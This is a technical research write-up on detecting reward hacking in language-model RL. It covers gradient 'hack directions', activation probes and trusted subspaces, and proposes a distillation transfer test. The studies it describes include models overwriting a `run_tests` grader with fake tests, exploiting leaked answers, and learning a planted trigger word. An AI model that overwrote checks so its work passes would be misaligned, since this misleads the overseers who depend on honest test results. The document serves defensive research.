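
After one update, B is no longer zero and A starts to receive a gradient. A hack direction computed at the start is zero in A's coordinates, so the researcher should recompute it at each checkpoint. A short warm-up before scoring also avoids the problem. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, examples chosen with gradients from Llama-2-7B before any warm-up gave an average score of 46.2 across three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for random examples. After a warm-up on 5% of the data, the average was 49.3. Some of the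 gain may come from Adam, whose running averages were available only after the warm-up. In a study of transfer, the warm-up data should contain no hacks, or the warm-up could teach the behavior under study.

### Scoring a batch without storing gradients

Another method keeps the model's own weights but never writes out a rollout's gradient. For a linear layer, let xₜ be the input at token t, and let δₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. The gradient of the layer's weights is the sum of δₜxₜᵀ over all tokens. If V is the part of v that belongs to this layer, the layer's share of the dot product is

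Σₜ δₜᵀ V xₜ

Ordinary backpropagation already computes every δₜ and xₜ, so the only extra work is multiplying the inputs by V. Adding the results over layers gives gᵢ · v for every rollout in the batch after a single backward pass. The cosine also needs the length of gᵢ. For each layer, the squared length is

Σₜ Σᵤ (δₜ · δᵤ)(xₜ · xᵤ)

where u also runs over the tokens. This sum requires a table with a row and a column for every token but not the gradient itself.

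*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) introduced the same idea for comparing two samples, calling it the "ghost dot-product". *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) explains each layer's result as the product of two similarities, one between the inputs and one between the gradients from the next layer. Two responses that need the same correction can therefore still have a small dot product if their contexts differ. With an Adam-aware version of the method, Ding and colleagues processed 87.85 samples per second, compared with 25.58 for a simple implementation.

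The output at one token also affects the loss at later tokens through attention, and δₜ includes those effects, so the terms δₜᵀVxₜ are not scores for individual tokens. To measure how much one token's own prediction contributes, the researcher has to backpropagate that token's loss separately.

### Random sketches

A researcher who wants to test many directions can compress each gradient once and keep the result. Multiplying a gradient by a fixed random matrix gives a much shorter vector, called a sketch, and approximately preserves dot products and cosines. The hack direction has to be multiplied by the same matrix.

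Xia and colleagues kept a sketch of 8,192 numbers for each example's gradient at each of four checkpoints, which filled 17.7 gigabytes in total. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, but scoring all the sketches against a new target then took less than a minute. Trying a dozen placebo directions, or rebuilding v from different pairs, therefore takes little extra compute.

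In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) saved compute and storage by putting rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices of only five layers and compressing the gradients to 1,024 numbers. They then scaled each result to length one. Compressing to that size adds an error of roughly 0.03 (1/√1,024) to a cosine similarity, enough to hide a single rollout's weak alignment with the hack direction.

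Keeping only part of the gradient is riskier than sketching all of it. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used a short SFT warm-up and GRPO to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then tried to identify the rollouts responsible. An early version of the code kept the first 65,536 coordinates of each gradient, which covered only about 43 rows of the token embedding table and none for the trigger. The corrected version used a CountSketch, which adds each coordinate, with a random sign, to one of 65,536 totals chosen at random, so every part of the model is included.

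### Choosing the pairs

Twenty pairs may be enough to detect a direction but not to measure it accurately. Suppose the difference within each pair consists of a shared hack component and unrelated noise four times as long. Averaging 20 pairs shrinks the noise to about 0.9 times the shared component, so v has a cosine of about 0.75 with the true direction. A researcher can check this by building two directions from ten pairs each and comparing them. In the same example, their cosine would be about 0.38. A value near zero would mean that the pairs have too little in common.

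Writing the pairs by hand gives close control over what differs between the two answers. If the hack is a wrong solution followed by a fake grader, and the clean answer is a correct solution, the resulting direction mixes cheating with being wrong, writing more code and defining an extra function. A better pair would use the same solution in both answers, then add the fake grader to one and a harmless helper function of the same length to the other. In some pairs, the shared solution should be wrong, because a direction that responds to bad code would also flag honest failures.

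Hand-written code may be unlikely under the student model because of its style, and unlikely tokens have large gradients. Pairs that the student generates itself avoid this problem. An untrained Qwen3-4B almost never hacks, so the researcher has to ask it to hack or sample from a checkpoint that already does. The gradient should still be computed with the ordinary prompt, because training uses that prompt, but the requested hack may again be unlikely under it. In the single-card adaptation, self-generated pairs sorted rollouts better when the direction came from weight gradients, and hand-written pairs did slightly better when it came from the model's main activations.

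Wang and colleagues split the gradients of real rollouts into two clusters instead of using pairs. They then use a language model to identify which cluster contains the hacks, based on 16 examples from near the center of each. The clusters therefore reflect the student's actual hacks, but the method assumes that hacking is the main difference between rollouts. In a batch with few hacks, the clusters could easily separate long solutions from short ones instead.

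The example's context matters as well as its wording. Nautiyal compared the gradient of "QZXBT" where it occurred in real responses with two target directions. The target taken from real responses had a positive cosine with that gradient in all three training seeds (0.23, 0.11 and 0.30). The target made by placing the word at the start of a reply had cosines of −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. For the replaceable grader, the fake `run_tests` should therefore come after a full solution, as it does in the student's rollouts.

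### Length, layers and diluted hacks

Many implementations average the loss over a response's tokens instead of summing it, which gives long responses smaller gradients. Xia and colleagues found that dot products then strongly favored short examples and led to worse training data, so they switched to cosines. Dividing a gradient by its token count doesn't change its cosine with a fixed v, but averaging does change v itself. If a clean answer has 200 tokens and the hack repeats them and adds 40 more, the shared tokens no longer cancel, and v includes −0.17 (200/240 − 1) times their average gradient. A rollout's score then also depends on how much it resembles ordinary code. Summing the losses avoids this, but the rollouts' gradients should use the same averaging as the training run if the goal is to predict that run's effect.

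Tokens unrelated to the hack dilute a response's gradient, which lowers its cosine with the hack direction v even when v is perfect. Suppose a response has 400 tokens, only one of which decides whether to hack, and all the token gradients have the same length and unrelated directions. The cosine would then be only about 0.05 (1/√400). The dot product of the summed gradient with v does not shrink on average, but the other 399 tokens add noise to it. In Nautiyal's experiments, the trigger's direction was visible in the gradient of the trigger tokens but not reliably in that of the whole response. Scoring only the tokens from the start of a suspicious function would help, but this requires locating the function first.

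The score also changes as the student learns to hack. At the decision to open a new `run_tests`, the pushes are the same as in SFT, so a hack contributes 1 − p to the dot product and a clean response contributes −p, where p is the student's probability of opening one. The gap is always 1, but both values fall as p rises, so a rule that flags every score above 0.5 would catch all the early hacks and none of the later ones. Comparing rollouts for the same prompt works better than a fixed threshold.

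The choice of layers can matter as much as the choice of loss. A single cosine over the whole model gives the most weight to layers with large gradients, while averaging one cosine per layer weights all layers equally. Wang and colleagues chose the five layers where the model's activations changed most from the layer before. On logic problems with Qwen3-4B, this improved their detection score (F1) by 4 to 10 percentage points over using adapters on every layer, and the calculation ran 3.6 times as fast. Rosser instead adjusted the coordinates within each layer, because the weights that the loss is most sensitive to would otherwise dominate the comparison. Researchers should fix these choices before looking at the hack labels, since trying many layers and reporting the best one would inflate the result.

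### Rewards can reverse the effect

In reinforcement learning, a rollout's gradient is multiplied by its advantage Aᵢ, so the predicted change becomes

change in D ≈ −η Aᵢ gᵢ · v

A negative advantage reverses a rollout's effect, because training then makes that rollout less likely. Suppose a group of 16 rollouts in the `run_tests` environment has one working hack, one failed attempt to hack and 14 honest failures. The working hack has an advantage of about 2.81, before any rescaling, and the other rollouts have −0.19. Suppose also that the working hack and the failed attempt each have a dot product of 6 with v, while each honest failure has −2. The working hack then adds 16.9 to the push towards hacking, and the failed attempt subtracts 1.1. The honest failures together add 5.3, because their advantages and dot products are both negative.

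The unweighted gradient is therefore the right one for recognizing hacks, and the weighted gradient for predicting the update's effect. A researcher needs to compute only the unweighted gradient and can multiply its sketch by the advantage later, as Nautiyal does. For a teacher's rollouts, the prediction also has to include the probability ratio and any clipping, since both change the gradient.

The dot product can also be misleading under GRPO because the size of a step's gradient depends partly on how many groups had mixed rewards. A group whose rollouts all earn the same reward contributes no gradient. In Nautiyal's experiments, ranking training steps by gradient size alone worked about as well as ranking them by scores that used a target direction.

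### A direction in activations

The average difference between the model's activations on hacks and on clean answers gives a hack direction in activation space. A rollout's score is the projection of its activations onto this direction. This method takes less compute than scoring gradients because it needs only a forward pass, and it can use the same pairs of hacks and clean answers.

The activation score measures how the model represents a response, whereas the gradient score measures how training on the response would change the model. A student that already hacks with near certainty may represent a hack very clearly, even though training on another example of it would produce almost no gradient. Activations also don't give the sign or size of an update, because in the formula for a linear layer they correspond only to xₜ, while the gradient also includes the correction δₜ.

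Xia and colleagues tested the two approaches on the same selection task. Choosing examples by the similarity of their final-layer activations gave 45.0 on MMLU and 46.8 on TyDi QA, below random selection on both. Wang and colleagues likewise found that clustering activations from their five layers detected hacks less well than clustering gradients on most training steps. In the single-card adaptation, however, a direction fitted to the true labels sorted rollouts better in activation space than in gradient space.

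### A trusted subspace instead of a hack direction

A hack direction can only represent exploits similar to those in its pairs. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates which directions honest training uses. It first compares the main direction of weight change at step 20 with that at step 80 in each of two reinforcement-learning runs. The average cosine between the two directions was about 0.8 in the run without hacking and about 0.2 lower in the run with hacking, where the cosine fell below 0.1 in some layers.

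Their method starts with a short period of supervised training on clean data. For each weight matrix, they take the resulting change and use a singular value decomposition to find its k strongest output directions. If these directions form the columns of U, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of their relative strengths, which add up to 1, each later gradient G becomes

U Λ Uᵀ G

Training discards everything outside the trusted directions. The method needs no examples of hacks, and it changes every update instead of scoring individual rollouts.

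Deng and colleagues tested this on math problems with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The prompts contained the correct answer in disguise, for example as a problem number, so the model could copy it instead of solving the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. With one trusted direction per matrix, the proxy reward did not reach that level in 400 steps, and with five or ten directions the model did not hack for about 200 steps. The table gives the true reward, measured without the hidden answers. The comparison methods penalize large gradients or favor solutions where small weight changes have little effect on the loss.

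| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The gap after two epochs is large, but the paper is a preliminary workshop study with one small model and one dataset, and it mentions no repeated seeds. If the stated batch size counts individual responses, two epochs are about 190 steps. The models with five and ten directions were known to stay free of hacking for longer than that, so in that case the table can't show how long the protection lasts. Restricting updates this severely might also slow the discovery of any shortcut, so projecting the gradients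 onto random directions would be a useful control.

The projection could also score individual rollouts by the share of each gradient's squared length that lies outside the trusted directions. In the three-weight example, if honest training changes only the second weight, the gradient (3, 1, 0) would lie 90% outside and (−1, 2, 0) only 20%. But (−3, 0, 0) would lie entirely outside, even though training on it would make hacks less likely because its cosine with v is −0.89. A high share would therefore mark a rollout as unlike the clean training data, whether it contains a new exploit or an honest skill that the clean data did not cover.

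## How well gradient alignment detects hacks and predicts transfer

A researcher could use a gradient score to detect which rollouts contain hacks, to predict whether a student trained on them will hack, or to trace learned hacking back to the rollouts that caused it. A score can succeed at one task and fail at the others. For example, a score that responds only to the text of a fake grader could detect every hack, but it would miss the honest answers that made GPT-4o-mini hack more. Testing detection requires labels on the rollouts, testing prediction requires the student's hack rate after training, and testing tracing requires retraining without the suspected rollouts.

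### Hack directions in the `run_tests` environment

In the single-card adaptation, the teacher's hacks were too easy to detect, so the developer tested detection in a new run where the student wrote all the rollouts. The developer saved the first checkpoint that produced both a hack and a correct solution, then measured how well the hacks among held-out rollouts could be identified using various directions.

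The measure was the F-score with β = 0.5:

F = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

P is precision, the share of flagged rollouts that are hacks, and R is recall, the share of hacks that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. This version of the score gives precision more weight because gradient routing still works when 40 to 50% of the hack labels are missing. The developer suspects that gradient routing tolerates false alarms less well, but nobody has tested this.

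| Source of the direction | Weight gradients | Main activations | Adapter output | Activations inside the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written pairs | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Self-generated pairs | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True labels | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

In gradient space, the direction from hand-written pairs did worse than the vampire placebo. The direction from self-generated pairs beat the placebo by 0.07, but this is weak evidence because the scores are erratic. At the adapter output, for example, a direction fitted to the true labels scored 0.15 lower than one from self-generated pairs, even though the true labels are better information. In gradient space, the direction fitted to true labels scored only 0.57, so better pairs alone may not produce a good detector.

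The F-score also depends on how common hacks are. A detector that flags every rollout scores 0.11 when 9% of them are hacks and 0.35 when 30% are. F-scores from studies with different shares of hacks are therefore not directly comparable.

### Gradient clusters on leaked answers

Wang and colleagues report much better detection from clustered gradients. Their method's F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was around 0.8 on logic and programming problems. A language model that read the responses scored about 0.4 on logic and 0.1 on programming. TRACE, which cuts the model's reasoning short and checks whether it can already give the rewarded answer, scored about 0.6 on both.

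The only labels are a language model's judgments of 16 examples per cluster, so a trained classifier does not explain the advantage. The tasks probably matter more. In the math and programming problems, the prompt leaks the answer in disguise, and a response counts as a hack if it is correct with the true leak but wrong when the researchers substitute a false one. Relying on a leak could affect the whole response, whereas overwriting a grader may depend on a single decision near the end, so the leak-based hack should be less diluted in the gradient of the whole response. On the logic problems, a hack is a correct choice whose reasoning GPT-5 judged faulty, so the method may be separating good reasoning from bad.

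The F1 scores are hard to interpret. By step 300, about 81% of the programming responses were hacks. If F1 treats hacks as the positive class, a detector that flagged every response at that step would score about 0.90, higher than the gradient method's typical 0.8.

The contents of the clusters are better evidence. Across five programming checkpoints, honest responses made up 55 to 59% of the cluster labeled honest and about 9% of the other. On math, the shares were 80% and 36% at step 5. The clusters are clearly related to hacking, but many hacks end up in the honest cluster. On programming, the language model that labeled the clusters rated 94 to 100% of the honest cluster's central examples as honest, so those examples make the cluster seem to contain fewer hacks than it does.

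Wang and colleagues also compared their method with simpler ones on math.

| Training step | Gradient clusters | Activation clusters | Text-embedding clusters | Linear classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The clustering methods failed at step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks. The algorithm tends to form clusters of similar size, so it split the hacks between them. This limits the methods to the period before hacking becomes widespread, when detection is also most useful.

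The linear classifier is a less convincing comparison because it seems to have been badly fitted. Although it was trained on labels, until step 20 it did worse than clustering the same activations without labels. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack the information needed to detect hacks.

Response length and gradient size don't seem to explain the result. At step 5 on math, hacks averaged 1,538 characters and other responses 1,461, with gradient norms of 0.23 and 0.24 respectively. The method also scales every gradient to a norm of one. But these checks don't cover how probable each response was under the model, which can also separate hacks from honest responses.

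### A shortcut direction built from ordinary sentences

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, detected hacks well in an environment very similar to the one with the replaceable grader. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems and let the models overwrite `run_tests()`. Unlike Qwen3-4B, both models often tried this from the first step. Most early attempts failed because the models' own solutions failed assertions in the replacement tests.

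After about ten steps, the models mostly switched to solving problems honestly. Around step 25 they returned to hacking, this time by writing replacement tests that only printed text. This "rebound" occurred with both models in all five random seeds. It came earlier when the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update was limited, and Phi-4-mini did not rebound on easier problems. These results support the explanation that the models went back to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward.

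The rebound also means that a hack direction could become outdated because the exploit changes, as well as because the student's weights do. In these runs, pairs based on hacks from the first ten steps would have contained graders full of assertions, while later successful hacks contained print statements.

Wu and Tang built a "shortcut" direction without using examples of the exploit. They wrote 80 code-free sentence pairs, 60 to build the direction and 20 to check it. In one pair, the first sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything because closures raise the score, and the second describes fixing the underlying problem. The direction is the average difference in last-token activations between the paired sentences. When they rebuilt it after reinforcement learning, its cosine with the original was at least 0.99, so training barely changed it.

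This direction separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUC of 0.97. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hack, so 0.5 is chance. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57.

This result is much better than the single-card adaptation's, and the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the difference. If the scores of hacks and non-hacks follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.97 allows an F-score (β = 0.5) of about 0.8 when 9% of rollouts are hacks. The best label-free direction in the adaptation's main activations had an F-score of 0.37.

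The timing of the rollouts may explain part of the gap. Wu and Tang appear to pool rollouts from the whole run, with most successful hacks coming late, while the adaptation used a single early checkpoint, where hacking had only just begun. In pooled rollouts, anything that drifts during training could separate hacks from other rollouts. General drift is less likely because scores stayed flat in a run where the models could not overwrite the grader, but comparing rollouts from the same step would be a cleaner test.

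Wu and Tang also used the score to lower the reward of suspicious rollouts. The table gives hack rates after training, including those with a language model as the detector.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty from a language-model judge | Penalty from the shortcut direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | not tested | 18.1% |

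The shortcut penalty worked better than the judge, but the description of the method appears to contain an error. It places the measurement at the last token of the prompt. All rollouts in a GRPO group share the same prompt, so their scores would be identical and the penalty would be zero. Presumably the measurement used the response. Repeating the training with a placebo direction would show how much of the benefit depends on the shortcut concept.

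The result supports detecting hacks from activations, but it doesn't show that gradients work equally well. It also doesn't measure what a new student would learn from the detected rollouts.

### When reading the response is enough

A complex detector is useful only if it finds something that a simple check misses. In a small experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to evaluate arithmetic expressions, but the grader also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model did not find this loophole on its own. The experimenter then made the problems longer, printed the wrong answer in the prompt as a supposed earlier attempt, and included an example that copied it. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the wrong answer every time.

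A linear probe on the activations detected these hacks with an AUC of 0.998, but checking whether the final answer matched the number in the prompt classified every response correctly. Ranking responses by the size of the answer gave an AUC of 0.98, and ranking them by the model's own output probability gave 0.91. Before the model wrote anything, the probe's AUC was only 0.565, so it gave no useful early warning.

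The experimenter then tried to produce a less obvious hack by requiring several lines of working. The model solved the problems without hacking instead, and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The experiment used one small model and one seed, so it doesn't show that disguised hacks are generally hard to learn.

The `run_tests` hack is just as easy to spot. Searching a response for a new definition of `run_tests` finds the attempts, and running the real tests shows which are hacks. The gradient score therefore has little practical value for detection here, although the exact labels make the environment a good place to test it. The score would be more useful for unfamiliar exploits, or for filtered rollouts that contain no hack but might still teach one.

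### Gradients before training and behavior afterwards

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients measured before fine-tuning match the behavior that follows. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers, which gave it an "evil" persona, and had a language model rate its later answers from 0 to 100.

Their score is also a cosine, but it uses the gradient with respect to the model's activations instead of its weights. It compares this gradient with a persona vector, the average difference between activations on evil answers and on benign ones. They reverse the sign of the gradient, so a positive cosine means training pushes the activations towards the persona.

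The study compared ordinary fine-tuning with two defenses. The first was inoculation prompting, here with prompts that ask for the trait. The second was preventative steering, which adds the persona vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards.

| Training on the malicious answers | Mean cosine before training | Evil rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.0122 | 91.7 |
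| Inoculation prompting | 0.0023 | 31.6 |
| Preventative steering | −0.0214 | 33.3 |

The cosine reflects whether a defense works, but not how well. Neutral prompts left the cosine at 0.0145 and prevented almost none of the change in behavior. Inoculation and steering were about equally effective, although steering changed the cosine much more.

The score also correctly predicted which persona vectors would protect against which traits. Steering with the evil vector made the cosine negative for both evil and sycophancy, but steering with the sycophancy vector made it negative only for sycophancy. At high strength, the evil vector lowered the sycophancy rating from 94.1 to 59.2. The sycophancy vector lowered the evil rating only from 91.7 to 81.4.

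But a negative cosine does not mean that a dataset is safe to train on. For sycophancy data with no defense, the mean cosine was slightly negative (−0.0013), yet the trained model's sycophancy rating was 94.1. In Qwen3-4B, a related measure was negative for data containing hallucinations, and the model still reached a hallucination rating of 99.2.

Grant and colleagues then changed the gradient's component along the evil vector during one epoch of training. Forcing it to push away from the evil persona cut the evil rating from 90.0 to 0.5 on the malicious data. Forcing it towards the persona raised the rating from zero to 97.7 on ordinary data. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect. These results show that the evil direction can affect what the model learns, although forcing the gradient towards evil on the malicious data also made the answers much less coherent.

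Removing the component altogether lowered the rating only from 90.0 to 89.6, so the model could evidently still learn the persona through other parts of the gradient. If hacking works the same way, a set of rollouts with no alignment to the hack direction could still teach a student to hack.

Without a defense, the cosine fell from 0.0122 to −0.0041 during training as the model acquired the persona. A low value late in training may mean that the model has already learned the behavior, just as the gradient towards a fake grader shrinks once the student reliably writes one.

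These experiments are evidence that a gradient measured in advance can help predict later behavior, but none of the traits tested was reward hacking. They also compare defenses and traits, whereas a study of transfer would compare sets of rollouts.

### Ranking teachers by the student's gradients

Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *In Good Graces*, use the student's gradients to predict which teacher will produce the most accurate student. They compute a gradient h for each of a teacher's responses, compress it with a random projection, and adjust it for length. They then divide the responses into C groups and calculate

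GRACE = (1/C) Σᵢ Tr(Σ̂₋ᵢ⁻¹ Σᵢ)

Σᵢ is the average of hhᵀ over group i. Σ̂₋ᵢ is the same average over all the other groups, with each gradient first scaled to length one and a small constant then added to the diagonal. Because of the inverse, a gradient adds more to its group's total when it points in a direction that the other responses' gradients rarely use, and a lower total suggests a better teacher. If 90% of the other gradients' squared length lies in one direction and 10% in another, a gradient of length one adds about 1.1 to the total in the first direction and 10 in the second (ignoring the small constant).

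The researchers tested 15 teachers on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, with a one-billion-parameter Llama student. The table shows the strength of each measure's rank correlation with the student's accuracy after distillation.

| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.86 |
| Gradient size | 0.53–0.55 |
| Diversity of gradient directions | 0.44 |
| Student's loss before training | 0.44 |
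| Teacher's own accuracy | 0.11 |

The teacher chosen by GRACE produced a student 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the best student, compared with 7.7 points for the most accurate teacher's student. GRACE scored teachers on 512 prompts with four responses each, about a sixtieth of the training data, so scoring took far less compute than training a student for every teacher.

GRACE estimates how well a student will learn from a teacher, but not which behaviors it will learn. A teacher that reliably adds the same fake grader might score well because its responses produce similar gradients, and the score wouldn't show whether the student would learn the solutions, the fake grader or both. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that repetitive text can also get a misleadingly good score because it can produce small gradients.

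They also ranked teachers by how well their gradients matched those of a validation set, which is closer to using a hack direction, but the scores were "not strongly predictive" of student accuracy. Xia and colleagues had more success using this approach to select individual examples from a varied dataset. All 15 teachers solved the same problems, so their average gradients may have been too similar to distinguish better teachers from worse ones. If two teachers solve the same coding problems and one of the teachers sometimes hacks, they could be just as hard to tell apart.

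### The missing transfer experiment

None of these studies measured both gradient alignment on a hacking teacher's rollouts and the hack rate of a student trained on those rollouts. Wang and colleagues came closest when they used their gradient clusters to filter training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking dominated, sampled responses from the model, and kept those with the correct final answer. They then selected from these responses using the gradient clusters, using TRACE, or at random, and fine-tuned the same model on the selected responses. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems.

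| Training data | True accuracy | Accuracy when the prompt leaks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| Random selection | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Selection by TRACE | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| Selection by gradient clusters | 23.3% | 32.8% |

The difference in true accuracy is modest for a test set of only 271 problems. The drop in accuracy on prompts with leaked answers is much larger and suggests that the model relied less on the leak. On math, gradient selection raised true accuracy to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for random selection, but accuracy with leaked answers was almost identical (45.7% and 45.8%).

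The gradient clusters probably helped because they removed hacks more reliably than the other filters. On math, 88% of the responses selected with them passed the test for honest solving, compared with 71% for TRACE. The experiment shows that a detector can make distillation safer, but not whether gradient alignment helps predict transfer once the number of hacks in the data is known. A direct test would compare sets of rollouts with equal numbers of hacks but different alignment.

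### Tracing a planted behavior to its rollouts

Testing a tracing method requires knowing which rollouts caused the behavior, so Nautiyal planted a link between "frobnitz" and "QZXBT". After a warm-up on ten examples, the model trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus of 8, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". A tracing method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

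In a separate set of runs with a similar setup, where the bonus was available throughout training, removing such rollouts and retraining lowered the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. The warm-up had already taught some of the link, so these figures cover only what reinforcement learning added.

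In the main experiment, Nautiyal first recorded one gradient per training step. Each method ranked the rollouts and selected the same number as had received the bonus. The table gives the share of selected rollouts that had received it.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the target behavior | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
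| Expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The cosine is less impressive when compared with gradient size, which uses no information about "QZXBT" and still does 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. Gradient size works because only groups with mixed rewards contribute a gradient, and the bonus creates such groups.

The `run_tests` hack could cause the same problem, since one successful hack among failed solutions also gives a group mixed rewards. Gradient size could therefore point to the steps where hacking began even if it contained no information about the kind of hack.

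When Nautiyal considered only steps in the bonus period with a nonzero gradient, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. This was nearly unavoidable, because all the rollouts in a step shared one recorded gradient, so even a perfect ranking of the steps would have beaten chance by only about 0.11.

Computing a separate gradient for each rollout removes that limit. The training logs did not contain the text of the original rollouts, so Nautiyal sampled new ones from the step-100 checkpoint and tested whether responses with "QZXBT" scored higher than others for the same prompt. This tests only detection, because the model had not been trained on the new rollouts.

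At this checkpoint, 82 to 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so a response without it was unusual for the model. The average log-probability of a response's tokens therefore separated the groups at least as well as any gradient score in the same sample. In the main sample for seed 2, the AUC was 0.724 for log-probability, 0.721 for gradient size, and 0.669 and 0.652 for the two cosine scores.

Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that log-probability could predict. The table gives the remaining AUCs with their 95% intervals.

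| Seed | Gradient size | Gradient direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) |
| 1 | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) |
| 2 | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |

No seed met the criterion set in advance, which required the gradient direction to be clearly better than both chance and gradient size. The direction beats chance in seeds 1 and 2, but size beats the direction in seeds 0 and 2. Because the results vary this much, a study with only one seed could have supported very different conclusions depending on the seed.

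Sampling new rollouts from the same checkpoint also lowered the direction's AUC for seed 1 from 0.624 to 0.526, which is compatible with chance. The intervals in the table do not include this variation between sets of rollouts, because they come from resampling within a single set.

Alignment was more consistent when measured on the "QZXBT" tokens alone, against a target built from real responses. In all three seeds, the lower end of its confidence interval was above the preset threshold of 0.05. But this result may not carry over to hacks, because "QZXBT" is a single made-up word and a fake grader spans many tokens.

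### What a score has to beat

These results suggest several controls for any score based on a hack direction. The controls take little compute, and each should use the same rollouts and measure of success as the hack direction.

| Control | How to compute it | What it means if the control does as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | Rank rollouts by the length of their gradients | The score may reflect the size of the update and nothing specific to hacking |
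| Log-probability | Average the student's log-probability over each response's tokens | The score may only separate usual from unusual text |
| Placebo direction | Build a direction in the same way from unrelated pairs | The content of the hack pairs may not matter |
| Random direction | Draw a random vector from the same space as the hack direction | The score may contain no useful direction |
| Text check | Search for an obvious sign of the exploit, such as a new `run_tests` | The gradients add nothing to detection |

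A cosine score still needs the gradient-size control. The cosine removes each gradient's length, but short or surprising responses can have gradients that are larger and also point in different directions. For prediction, the control should use the gradient's length multiplied by the size of the advantage.

Log-probability needs a separate check at each checkpoint because its relationship with hacking can reverse. Before a student learns to overwrite the grader, hacks contain a very unlikely decision, but once it hacks in most responses, the honest responses become the unlikely ones. Pooling both periods could make log-probability look unrelated to hacking even though it separates hacks from honest responses well within each period. Nautiyal also compared responses with similar log-probabilities, which avoids assuming a linear relationship but leaves fewer pairs to compare.

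A placebo is usually a stricter control than a random direction, as the vampire direction was in the single-card adaptation. But one placebo could do unusually well or badly by chance, so it is better to build several from different contrasts. If the hack direction is no better than 19 comparable placebos, it has only a one-in-20 chance of beating them all. The hack direction should also beat the placebos on newly sampled rollouts and with other training seeds.

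## Designing a short test before the full sweep

A researcher who runs a full sweep assumes several things about a particular teacher and student, including that the hack transfers at all and that the runs last long enough for hacking to appear. A short test can show that one of these assumptions is wrong before the researcher starts the long runs. The researcher has to write down beforehand which result would show this, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterward.

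The following four-stage test for the `run_tests` environment is a proposal based on the evidence so far, not an established protocol, and its thresholds are judgment calls.

The student is an untrained Qwen3-4B. The teacher must write both hacks and honest solutions, because one arm of the test uses the honest ones. A fully trained hacker is a poor choice because it writes few honest solutions. The models that Wong and colleagues trained overwrote the grader in about 93% of evaluation rollouts. The 20-step checkpoint from the single-card adaptation, *vgrout-bootstrap-leetcode-s43*, is a ready-made alternative. It learned the hack partly from another teacher's demonstrations, but that doesn't matter because the test measures only what the student learns from this checkpoint's own rollouts.

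### Stage 1: count and read the pool

The researcher samples 16 rollouts from the teacher on each of 200 training problems, which gives a pool of 3,200. A program runs the real tests on each rollout and checks whether it redefines `run_tests`, then sorts it into one of the environment's five classes.

This count could change the plan. The checkpoint's model card gives a hack rate of about 9% during training. The card for the earlier checkpoint, *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)*, gives about 84% for the same 20-step model on held-out problems, and neither card explains the difference. The pool could contain about 290 hacks or about 2,700. A first batch of 32 rollouts would show which rate is closer, since it should contain about three hacks at 9% and about 27 at 84%.

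The later stages need 120 problems on which the teacher produced at least one hack and at least one correct, honest solution. Twenty of them supply the pairs for the hack direction, and the other hundred supply the training data. Because both kinds of rollout come from the same problems, differences in topic or difficulty can't be mistaken for an effect of the hack. If fewer than 120 problems qualify, the researcher samples more or picks a different checkpoint before continuing.

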